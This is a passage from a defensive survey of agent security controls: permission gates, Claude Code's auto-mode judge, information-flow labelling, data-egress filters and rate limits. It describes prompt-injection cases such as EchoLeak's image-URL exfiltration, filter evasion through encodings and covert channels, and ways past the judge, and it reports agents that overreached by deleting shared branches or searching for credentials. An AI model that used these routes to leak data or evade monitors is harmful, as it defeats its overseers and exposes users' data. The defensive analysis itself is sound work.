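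Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield in AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both agent and judge. Against the strongest of three fixed attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 47.69% to 2.07%, while benign task completion rose from 69.07% to 73.20%. In the same test, a classifier that screened tool results cut attack success to 7.95%, but benign task completion fell to 41.24%. Task Shield can stop an attack it doesn't detect if the resulting call is unrelated to the task. It did worst in the bank setting, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded, perhaps because malicious payments resemble requested payments more closely than malicious calendar entries resemble requested entries.

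These figures come from an old model and attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks could work, since the judge is itself a language model. The scoring is also lenient, because a small contribution to any one goal is enough for an action to pass. A payment to a forged account contributes to the goal "pay the invoices due this week", so Task Shield would probably let it through. Requests that delegate the choice of action are even harder to check. If a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can insert tasks that count as part of the user's request.

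#### Human approval

People can use knowledge that no gate receives, such as a conversation with the supplier last week. But agents ask for approval often, and people tend to stop reading requests after approving many of them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts.

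A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Although some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, they suggest that people read a plan more closely than they read repeated requests to run commands.

Poor approval prompts make user review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

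*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products whose agents ask less often, requesting approval for a whole plan or session. The accounts-payable agent could present Monday's thirty payments as one list, with the two changed account numbers at the top. The software would then have to check each payment against the approved list, since the agent might depart from it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests linking a proposed action to earlier ones on the approval screen and showing their combined consequence. The clerk would then notice that a £4,000 payment was the third to the same supplier that day.

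People can also set rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, a model reviewed the actions for the second, and the third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. The rule-writers let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who reviewed each action and 46% for the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time.

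### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a model that judges the agent's actions. Anthropic designed it mainly for overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, and for mistakes about what an action affects. In one incident at the company, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it also deleted branches on the shared server. In another, an agent that could not log in began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials, which might have been meant for a different task.

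The first layer, the input probe, adds warnings to suspicious tool results. The second, the action gate, sorts tool calls into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Treatment in the March 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | Run without review |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | Run without review |
| 3 | Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, outside services, files elsewhere, handing work to another agent | Go to the model judge |

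Tier 2 lets file edits skip review because they are most of what a coding agent does, and review would slow every edit. Anthropic reasoned that developers can inspect and reverse edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as the one for "python", because they would let the riskiest commands skip the judge.

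#### Two stages

The judge first answers yes or no without writing out its reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most calls pass and run at once. If the first answer is to block, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, which is slower and more expensive.

Both stages compare the call with more than twenty default rules covering actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. They then check whether the user has consented. By default, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, a user who wants to clear a block on overwriting a shared branch has to name the branch. Saying only "you can force-push" (the command for overwriting it) leaves the block in place.

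#### What the judge does not receive

In the March design, the software removes two things from the record before the judge reads it. One is everything the agent has written in its own words. An agent trying to finish its task can write a persuasive justification, for example that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and a judge that read it might accept it.

The judge also doesn't receive tool results, where hostile text usually enters. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the company's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The judge never reads the file, but it can still tell that nobody asked for passwords to go to an outside address. An attacker therefore has to use text the judge never receives to make the agent produce a call the judge accepts.

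This protection has a drawback. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the judge can't tell whether the agent found that number in a database or made it up. Anthropic also tried giving the judge the agent's words and the tool results, but this made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

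Later versions restore some of the missing facts from sources the attacker is less likely to control. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the judge the result. For the accounts-payable agent, the software could likewise look up the supplier's account on file and add it to the evidence for each payment.

#### Denials and breakdowns

If the judge blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. In the March design, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to the current documentation, such a run continues without the blocked action. If the judge returns no verdict, perhaps because a connection has failed, Claude Code denies the action, so the gate fails closed.

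### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic reported three tests with the March design. The table gives the results for the first stage alone and for both together.

| Test set | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

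The first stage would have blocked about 850 of the real calls, and the second stage released all but about 40 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 20 such calls has about a 92% chance of finishing without a wrongful block, if the errors are independent. But the second stage also let through more harmful actions, and the miss rate on overeager actions more than doubled.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had approved it. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

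The measured miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. A judge may also find those harder to catch.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar gate, called Auto-review, which applies only when the agent tries to act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review's judge reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the judge in testing, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request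 that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the judge does not review actions.

### AmPermBench: ambiguous requests and unseen edits

In April 2026, researchers outside the company reported a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request has a definite correct scope, but the environment also contains similar items that the agent must leave alone. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the list also contains jobs for ticket 4819 and jobs that belong to other people.

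The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second model, Claude Opus, labeled each action by comparing it with the correct scope. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Harmful | Missed | Miss rate | Harmless | Blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |
| 160 that the judge reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
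| 93 file edits that skipped the judge | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |

The file edits are a gap in the design. Ji and colleagues kept the list of jobs in a file inside the project folder, and the usual command for cancelling a job was often unavailable. In one example they trace, the judge blocks a command to cancel a job for the wrong ticket. Deleting that job's entry from the file has the same effect, but it runs without review because it counts as an ordinary tier 2 edit. The agent used whichever tool was available and was not trying to evade anything.

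An operator of the accounts-payable agent could make the same mistake by restricting payments to accounts on file but letting the agent edit the supplier records. The agent could then copy the forged account number into the records as a routine update, and the payment would pass the check.

The unseen edits explain only part of the result. Even if the judge had reviewed them and done as well as it did on the other actions, the overall miss rate would have been about 70%. The tasks explain more of the gap from Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases were actions that an employee or a later review had picked out as wrong, and many kinds of overreach, such as overwriting shared history, look dangerous in themselves. In AmPermBench, cancelling the wrong job may differ from cancelling the right one only by a digit in the job's name. To catch the error, the judge would need to know who owns the job,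 which is often in the tool results that it doesn't receive.

Other results in the test fit this explanation. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks accounts for some of that gap. In higher-stakes settings, such as live systems, the judge blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe. The miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent completed 32.8% of all tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate.

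Ji and colleagues say that their figures should not be read as rates for ordinary use, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous and tested one model in a simulated environment. Anthropic has also changed the gate since April. Edits inside the project folder still skip the judge, but now with an exception for a list of protected paths.

### The case for making it the default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans and published new evidence comparing it with human approval.

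#### Planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

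This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but 13.6% may be too low for people at work, because the testers were in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. In Yan's study, people who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones, and the model reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference too small to favour either. Those participants had only 18 actions to review and no other task. Human approval seems to work much better when requests are few and the person's job is to judge them.

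The judge's 89% also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. On the ambiguous actions in AmPermBench that reached it, an earlier version of the judge caught about 30%.

#### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored harm on a ten-point scale, and "serious" meant at least 7, roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database.

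These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, in accounts that allow the use of their data. If those systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share of flagged auto-mode sessions with serious harm will look smaller. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing delicate work on live systems may be more likely to approve each step by hand. The result is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it can't separate the effect of the gate from differences in the work.

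#### Injection attempts

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without the gate, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two successes in total if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The gate had almost nothing to stop, so the result is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to injection.

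The Codex figures from the same test are more informative about gates. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the gate cut successful attacks by about 70%. Shortly before Anthropic published these results, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

#### Attacks on the gate itself

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones the judge would miss. Anthropic then gave the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

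According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said before these results came out that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way past auto mode later in August. Rehberger says it worked 80% of the time.

Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the attack success rate of zero in 720. A fixed test set can compare a gate with a person on identical cases, but it covers only the attacks and mistakes its designers included. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even attacks of the same kind could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence, given that none succeeded in the 72 tested.

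Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. For the accounts-payable agent, a clerk could approve only new or changed bank details, which would follow that advice without bringing back approval fatigue. Such changes might come up a few times a month, so the clerk would have time to phone the supplier about each one.

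## Output controls on data: limiting what can leave and where it can go

An agent can leak information through a call that looks like ordinary work. Suppose the accounts-payable agent answers a supplier's question about a late payment and includes another supplier's bank details. Sending replies is part of its job, so a gate that checks only whether the agent may use the email tool will let the message through. Controls on data check what a message contains and who will receive it.

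### Ways out

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes data leaving through images, links and tool calls. Data can also leave the accounts-payable agent in a few other ways.

| Exit | Example | What completes the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the user | The agent shows the clerk salaries that the clerk has no right to see | The display itself |
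| Email | A reply to one supplier includes another's bank details | The mail server |
| Link | The agent's answer has a link with an account number in its address | The clerk, by clicking |
| Image | The same address, but for an image | The clerk's browser, automatically |
| Tool argument | The agent types a supplier's details into a web search | The search service |
| Message to another agent | The agent forwards the whole inbox to the treasury agent | The treasury agent, if it later emails an outsider |

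Even a tool that only reads sends something out through its arguments, which operators can easily overlook. To fetch a web page, for example, an agent has to send the page's address, which can contain data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests an agent with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. The backdoor makes the agent put encoded notes from the session into such an address. Filters on the retrieved pages didn't stop the leak because the stolen data was in the request.

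An agent can leak information without sending any confidential text. Microsoft notes that if an attacker can observe whether the agent calls a certain tool, that alone reveals one bit. For example, the accounts-payable agent might open an attacker's web page only if a particular supplier is owed money, and the request would contain nothing for a filter to remove.

### Redaction

A data-loss filter scans outgoing text for sensitive data, then blocks the message or removes the data. Some filters look for patterns, such as any number with the length and check digits of a bank account. Others compare the text with a list of actual secrets. Patterns catch numbers that nobody has listed, but they also flag invoice numbers that fit the same pattern. Both types are useful against accidents, such as the agent pasting a whole ledger into an email.

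However, neither type checks whether the recipient is entitled to the data. For example, a supplier's account number is harmless in a payment confirmation to that supplier, but emailing it to the supplier's competitor would be a leak.

An attacker can also have the agent disguise the data. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested a filter that undid known encodings before searching for a secret. The filter failed every time against ROT13, a simple letter substitution it had not been built to undo. Adding ROT13 to the filter would fix that case, but many other encodings exist. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check on a fixed set of encodings and acknowledges that the check misses secrets the agent paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces.

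Some ways of hiding data leave the visible words unchanged. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) gives the example of a key encoded in the spaces between words. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of detecting hidden data in 126 scenarios, scoring each by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A detector that used only the output scored 0.518, barely better than chance, while one that read the model's internal activity scored 0.918. Companies that use a model through a provider's API usually can't access that internal activity.

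A more basic problem is that a secret kept in the prompt can leak through unrelated output. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), small models held a four-digit PIN in their context while they produced unrelated lists of numbers. For each of the 10,000 possible PINs, an observer calculated how likely the model would be to produce those lists. With about 20 lists from the model Qwen3-8B, this recovered 48% of the PINs exactly. The attack needs access to the same model's probabilities, so it mainly concerns models that anyone can download, and nobody has shown that it works on longer secrets. But no filter on the text could prevent it. Keeping a password inside the payment tool is safer because the model never receives it.

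### Destinations and networks

A destination allow-list permits messages only to approved addresses, regardless of content. In Rahman and Kim's simulation, an agent holding a fake secret summarised a web page designed to make it send the secret elsewhere. An allow-list with one trusted address stopped every leak, including the encoded ones.

The model's own judgement was less reliable. GPT-4o ignored ten kinds of plainly worded attack, but when the page presented the secret as a checksum that the request required, it sent the secret in all 20 trials. It also accepted look-alikes of the trusted address, one in 40% of trials and another in 70%. Software that compares the full address doesn't make that mistake. GPT-4o is an old model and the agent took only one step, so these leak rates may not apply to current agents, but the allow-list's result doesn't depend on the model.

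Network limits apply the same idea to every connection from a machine. A firewall can block connections to an unapproved address, even from a script the agent wrote itself, but only when the traffic passes through that firewall. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from the user's inbox. The request came from the service's servers, so the user's company might have had no record of it.

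An attacker can also influence an approved destination. A registered supplier may be dishonest, or someone may have broken into its mailbox. If the list permits all of GitHub, the code-hosting site, the agent can post secrets in a public project there. The list therefore has to be narrow, which works much better for an accounts-payable agent with known suppliers than for a research agent that must open unfamiliar sites.

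### EchoLeak

Some approved services will fetch any other address on request, so they can pass data on to an attacker. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by the security research group Aim Labs, used one of these services. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from company emails and files. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked a question and Copilot retrieved the email, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then sent the data out when it requested the image.

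| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | The email read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links and images from the answer | The filter recognised only some of the ways to write them |
| The employee's caution about clicking | Browsers load images without a click |
| List of sites from which the page could load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses |

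An employee who read the answer carefully would not have noticed the theft. The email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, and according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the result would have looked like a broken image. Filtering the visible answer was not enough because the data left when the browser processed the answer, and the chat page could display link formats that the filter didn't recognise.

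Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published the details, and knew of no customers harmed by attackers. In July, Microsoft wrote that it responds to such reports by blocking the whole class of leak.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar leak in the same product a year later. The attack began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot neutralised the image in its answer only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. Bing, which was on the allow-list, passed the data on. Microsoft has patched this flaw too. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the page displays it and checking allow-lists for services that fetch addresses on request.

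### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control relies on where each piece of data came from and who may read it, so the wording doesn't matter. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each value, one for whether its source is trusted and one for its permitted readers. When the agent combines values, the result inherits the stricter label of each kind:

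- Source: the result is trusted only if every input is trusted.
- Readers: the result's readers are R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, the people who may read every input.

In the accounts-payable agent, the labels might look like this.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's record, with an account ending 1111 | Trusted | Clerk, A |
| Supplier B's record, with an account ending 2222 | Trusted | Clerk, B |
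| Email in A's name, giving an account ending 9999 | Untrusted | Clerk, A |
| Account number copied from that email | Untrusted | Clerk, A |
| Draft reply that uses both suppliers' records | Trusted | Clerk |

The operator then allows the payment tool to run only if the decision to pay and the account number are both trusted, and the email tool to run only if every recipient is a permitted reader. Suppose the accounting system shows that the company owes A £4,200. If the agent proposes to pay the account ending 9999, the software blocks the payment because that number came only from an untrusted email. It does so whether the email contained a hidden instruction or just a false number.

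The draft reply can't go to either supplier, since only the clerk may read both records. This remains true even if the agent translates or encodes the reply, because the software calculates the labels from the inputs.

Like a fixed rule on accounts, the rule on payments blocks a genuine change of bank until the clerk has confirmed it and updated A's record. The labels must also stay attached to data when it is stored, or the agent could remove the emailed number's label by saving the number in A's record.

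### FIDES

In the simplest version of this scheme, the agent can't make any payments once it has read an email. Nobody can tell which parts of the prompt influenced a model's output, so everything the model produces after reading the email is labeled untrusted, including a decision to pay the account on file.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt. It stores the email and gives the model a placeholder, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs a fact from the email, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no when asked whether the supplier disputes the invoice. The operator can choose to trust such an answer because a hostile email could at most delay the payment, not redirect it to another account.

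Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives benign task completion in per cent.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules | FIDES, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The rules alone reduced the number of successful attacks on the ordinary agent from 152 to zero. FIDES also had none with the rules on, so its advantage over the ordinary agent with rules is completing more tasks, about 50% against 42% on average. An agent with no protection completes 84%. Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the placeholders. Using OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at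 length, raised completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

Real attacks might succeed more often than these. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but an operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data can't flow directly to someone outside its permitted readers. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls or when it calls them. The guarantee assumes correct labels, an honest user and honest tool descriptions. A hostile email can still corrupt the second model's answer, for example by making the model return an empty summary.

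Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, which removes the protection without warning. The framework can also send blocked calls to a person for approval, but this risks approval fatigue.

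### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything from outside. A model turns the user's request into a short program. A hostile email can then change values in the program but can't add a step. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as separating control flow, the order of the steps, from data flow. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the program is written in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter tracks the labels as the program runs. If an account number came from an email, the interpreter can block it from reaching the payment tool.

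The labels disappear if a value enters the model's conversation, for instance when the program prints it. A fixed program also suits routine payments better than an open request such as "deal with whatever is in the inbox", where the agent has to read the messages before it can plan. CaMeL does not protect against a dishonest clerk, because the program comes from the user's request.

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a wider study of combined defences, measured how much CaMeL reduced the agent's performance in AgentDojo. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

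| Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Benign task completion | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| User's task completed under attack | 63.8% | 27.1% |
| Attack success rate | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Attacked runs with a successful attack or any call that could change something | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| Tokens used, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Average time per benign task | 15.2 s | 143.3 s |

The 30.0% is 12 tasks out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. The fourth row shows that in 240 attacked runs, CaMeL never made a payment, sent a message or changed a file, even when the user had asked it to, so its attack success rate of zero is weak evidence that it can distinguish good payments from bad ones.

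These results may depend heavily on how well Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the programs that CaMeL needs. They are also hard to compare with the 50% for FIDES, because Costa and colleagues used a different model and their own rules, and adjusted the model's instructions on some of the benchmark's tasks. Chen and colleagues ran a design that another team had built, which is closer to what a company would do but may not show the design at its best.

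### Cheaper designs

Kim and colleagues consider the added running time of such methods a barrier for agents that must respond quickly. Several designs from 2026 try to reduce this added time. TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, moves the checking to before the program runs. The agent writes its program in Scala, and the standard compiler rejects it if confidential data could escape. TACIT needs no special interpreter and lets the agent use kinds of function that CaMeL forbids.

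Another approach reduces false alarms by working out what influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with a system called NeuroTaint. In 140 harmless cases where the tracked data had no effect on the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 1. NeuroTaint also found 37 of 40 cases in which data had changed the agent's choice of steps, compared with 17 for FIDES. Because it missed three, an operator can't rely on it to catch every case. NeuroTaint did worse than FIDES on 14 harmless cases in which several sources covered similar topics, wrongly flagging all 14 while FIDES flagged 9.

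PACE has the smallest reported effect on task completion. It turns the user's request into a set of permissions, such as making payments this week to suppliers on file, and text from an email can't widen them. Just before a tool call runs, PACE checks the call's effects against those permissions and traces whether untrusted or confidential data could have influenced the call. Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons, and its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. None of 30 adaptive attacks succeeded.

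But Li and colleagues tested only one of the two versions of PACE they describe. The untested version has the full mathematical guarantee and keeps every block that the tracing requires. The tested version can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises it, so the three-point loss applies to a system without that guarantee.

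## Rate controls: limiting speed, volume and spending

An agent that makes only permitted payments can still make too many of them. Rate controls count actions instead of evaluating them, so they work the same way whether the cause is an attacker, a faulty tool or a model error. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its allied counterparts recommend them for interrupting long-running tasks and disrupting malicious workflows.

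### What to count

| Quantity | Harm it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A person or script flooding the agent | One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls |
| Tokens | The bill for using the model | Charges from paid tools |
| Tool calls | Loops | A single call with a large effect |
| Money | False payments, cloud charges | Harm without a price, such as a deletion |
| Records read | Bulk theft of data | Theft of a few valuable records |
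| Recipients | Mass emailing | One recipient who receives everything |
| Retries | Repeated attempts at a failing call | Loops in which every call succeeds |
| Sub-agents | Multiplication of the other limits | One agent working quickly |

Operators sometimes limit calls when they mean to limit spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents of agents overspending, drawn from public bug reports on software for building agents. Khan searched specifically for such reports, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. In a follow-up test, Khan put an agent in a retry loop with a spending cap of about half a US cent and ran it on models from three providers. Limits on the number of calls let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the cap, because some models produced much longer outputs than others. Controls that tracked spending but checked it after each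 call allowed one call too many.

Khan's own design never exceeded the cap because it reserves the money first. Let B be the budget, q the most a call could cost and c its actual cost. The software allows a call only if

money already spent + money reserved for other calls + q ≤ B

and returns the unused q − c afterwards. As long as c never exceeds q, total spending can't exceed B.

A call's cost is hard to estimate in advance. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so the software could refuse a call that was within the agent's budget. A more exact method came close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call. Estimates can also be too low for models that reason at length, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

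### Whose actions count

A per-user limit stops one clerk from using up everyone's allowance, but an attacker whose email reaches twenty clerks can draw on twenty allowances. A per-session limit resets with every new session, so if the accounts-payable agent opens a session for each incoming email, the attacker can get around it by sending more emails. An organisation-wide limit covers all of these cases, but one runaway agent can use it up and stop everyone's work. Operators therefore need limits at several levels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends budgets for each task and each user, and a limit shared by all agents that use the same API key (the credential for a paid service).

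A limit on each agent doesn't cap the total if agents can start other agents. Suppose an agent may make ten payments an hour and starts four helpers, each with its own limit of ten. Together they can make fifty payments an hour. If helpers can start more helpers, the total has no limit.

One solution is to take the helper's allowance out of its parent's. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, does this for tokens, tool calls and money. If a parent's allowance for something is limited, its helper's must be too. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could add £100 to its own allowance by giving a helper minus £100, but the developers have fixed this. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead counts each action against the limits of the agent that performs it and of every agent above it in the chain. If the original agent is limited to ten payments, ten payments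 by any combination of its helpers will use up that limit.

Agents that share a budget can also overspend it if they check the balance at the same time. Suppose £1,000 remains and two agents each want to make a £900 payment. Both see enough money, so both pay. The software can prevent this by letting only one agent at a time check the balance and deduct from it. When Khan reproduced the fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, while three correctly built versions never did.

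### Token buckets and the largest possible loss

A token bucket is a common way to limit speed while allowing short bursts. Its "tokens" are permits, not tokens of text. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r an hour. Each action uses one, and when the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait.

In any period of T hours, the agent starts with at most b permits and gains at most rT more. The number of actions is therefore at most

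b + rT

and if each action can lose at most v, the total loss is at most v(b + rT).

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a burst capacity of 5 payments, a refill rate of 10 an hour and a cap of £500 on each payment. If an attacker takes control and nobody stops the agent for two hours, it can make at most 5 + (10 × 2) = 25 payments, for a maximum loss of £12,500. The time in this calculation runs until somebody stops the agent, so an alert that arrives on Friday evening doesn't limit the loss if nobody reads it before Monday.

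| Change to the example | Payments | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | £12,500 |
| Burst capacity of 1 | 21 | £10,500 |
| Refill of 5 an hour | 15 | £7,500 |
| Detection after 1 hour | 15 | £7,500 |
| Cap of £250 per payment | 25 | £6,250 |
| Detection after 24 hours | 245 | £122,500 |
| Four helpers with their own buckets | 125 | £62,500 |

Without a cap on value, a single £50,000 payment would use only one permit but exceed all but the last two of these losses. With a £500 cap, a clerk would have to approve larger invoices. The agent could get around the cap by splitting a £4,200 invoice into nine payments, so the company should also limit the daily total paid to each supplier.

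A counter that resets at a fixed time limits short bursts less tightly than a token bucket does. If the counter allows ten payments a day and resets at midnight, an agent could make ten just before midnight and ten just after. A token bucket with capacity b = 10 and refill rate r = 10 a day allows about ten in those few minutes, although it still allows twenty over a full day.

### Task budgets

A token bucket refills, so an agent that never finishes can keep spending indefinitely. A task budget instead sets a fixed allowance for one job. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies attacks that inflate an agent's bill and evaluates three sets of limits.

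| Setting | Tokens per session | Tokens per turn | Tool turns in a row | Total tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20,000 | 8,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Moderate | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Relaxed | 200,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 30 |

These limits suit short tasks such as answering a customer's question. Even the relaxed setting would stop the accounts-payable agent partway through thirty payments, because the agent has to look up each invoice as well as pay it.

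Token limits are useful even when the agent makes few calls, because the model normally receives the earlier conversation again at every step. If a tool returns 10,000 tokens and the agent then makes 20 more model calls, that one result adds 200,000 tokens of input. Limiting the length of tool results prevents much of this cost, but it may cut off something the agent needs.

An agent can also waste a budget by failing and starting again. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a retry never adds money to the budget.

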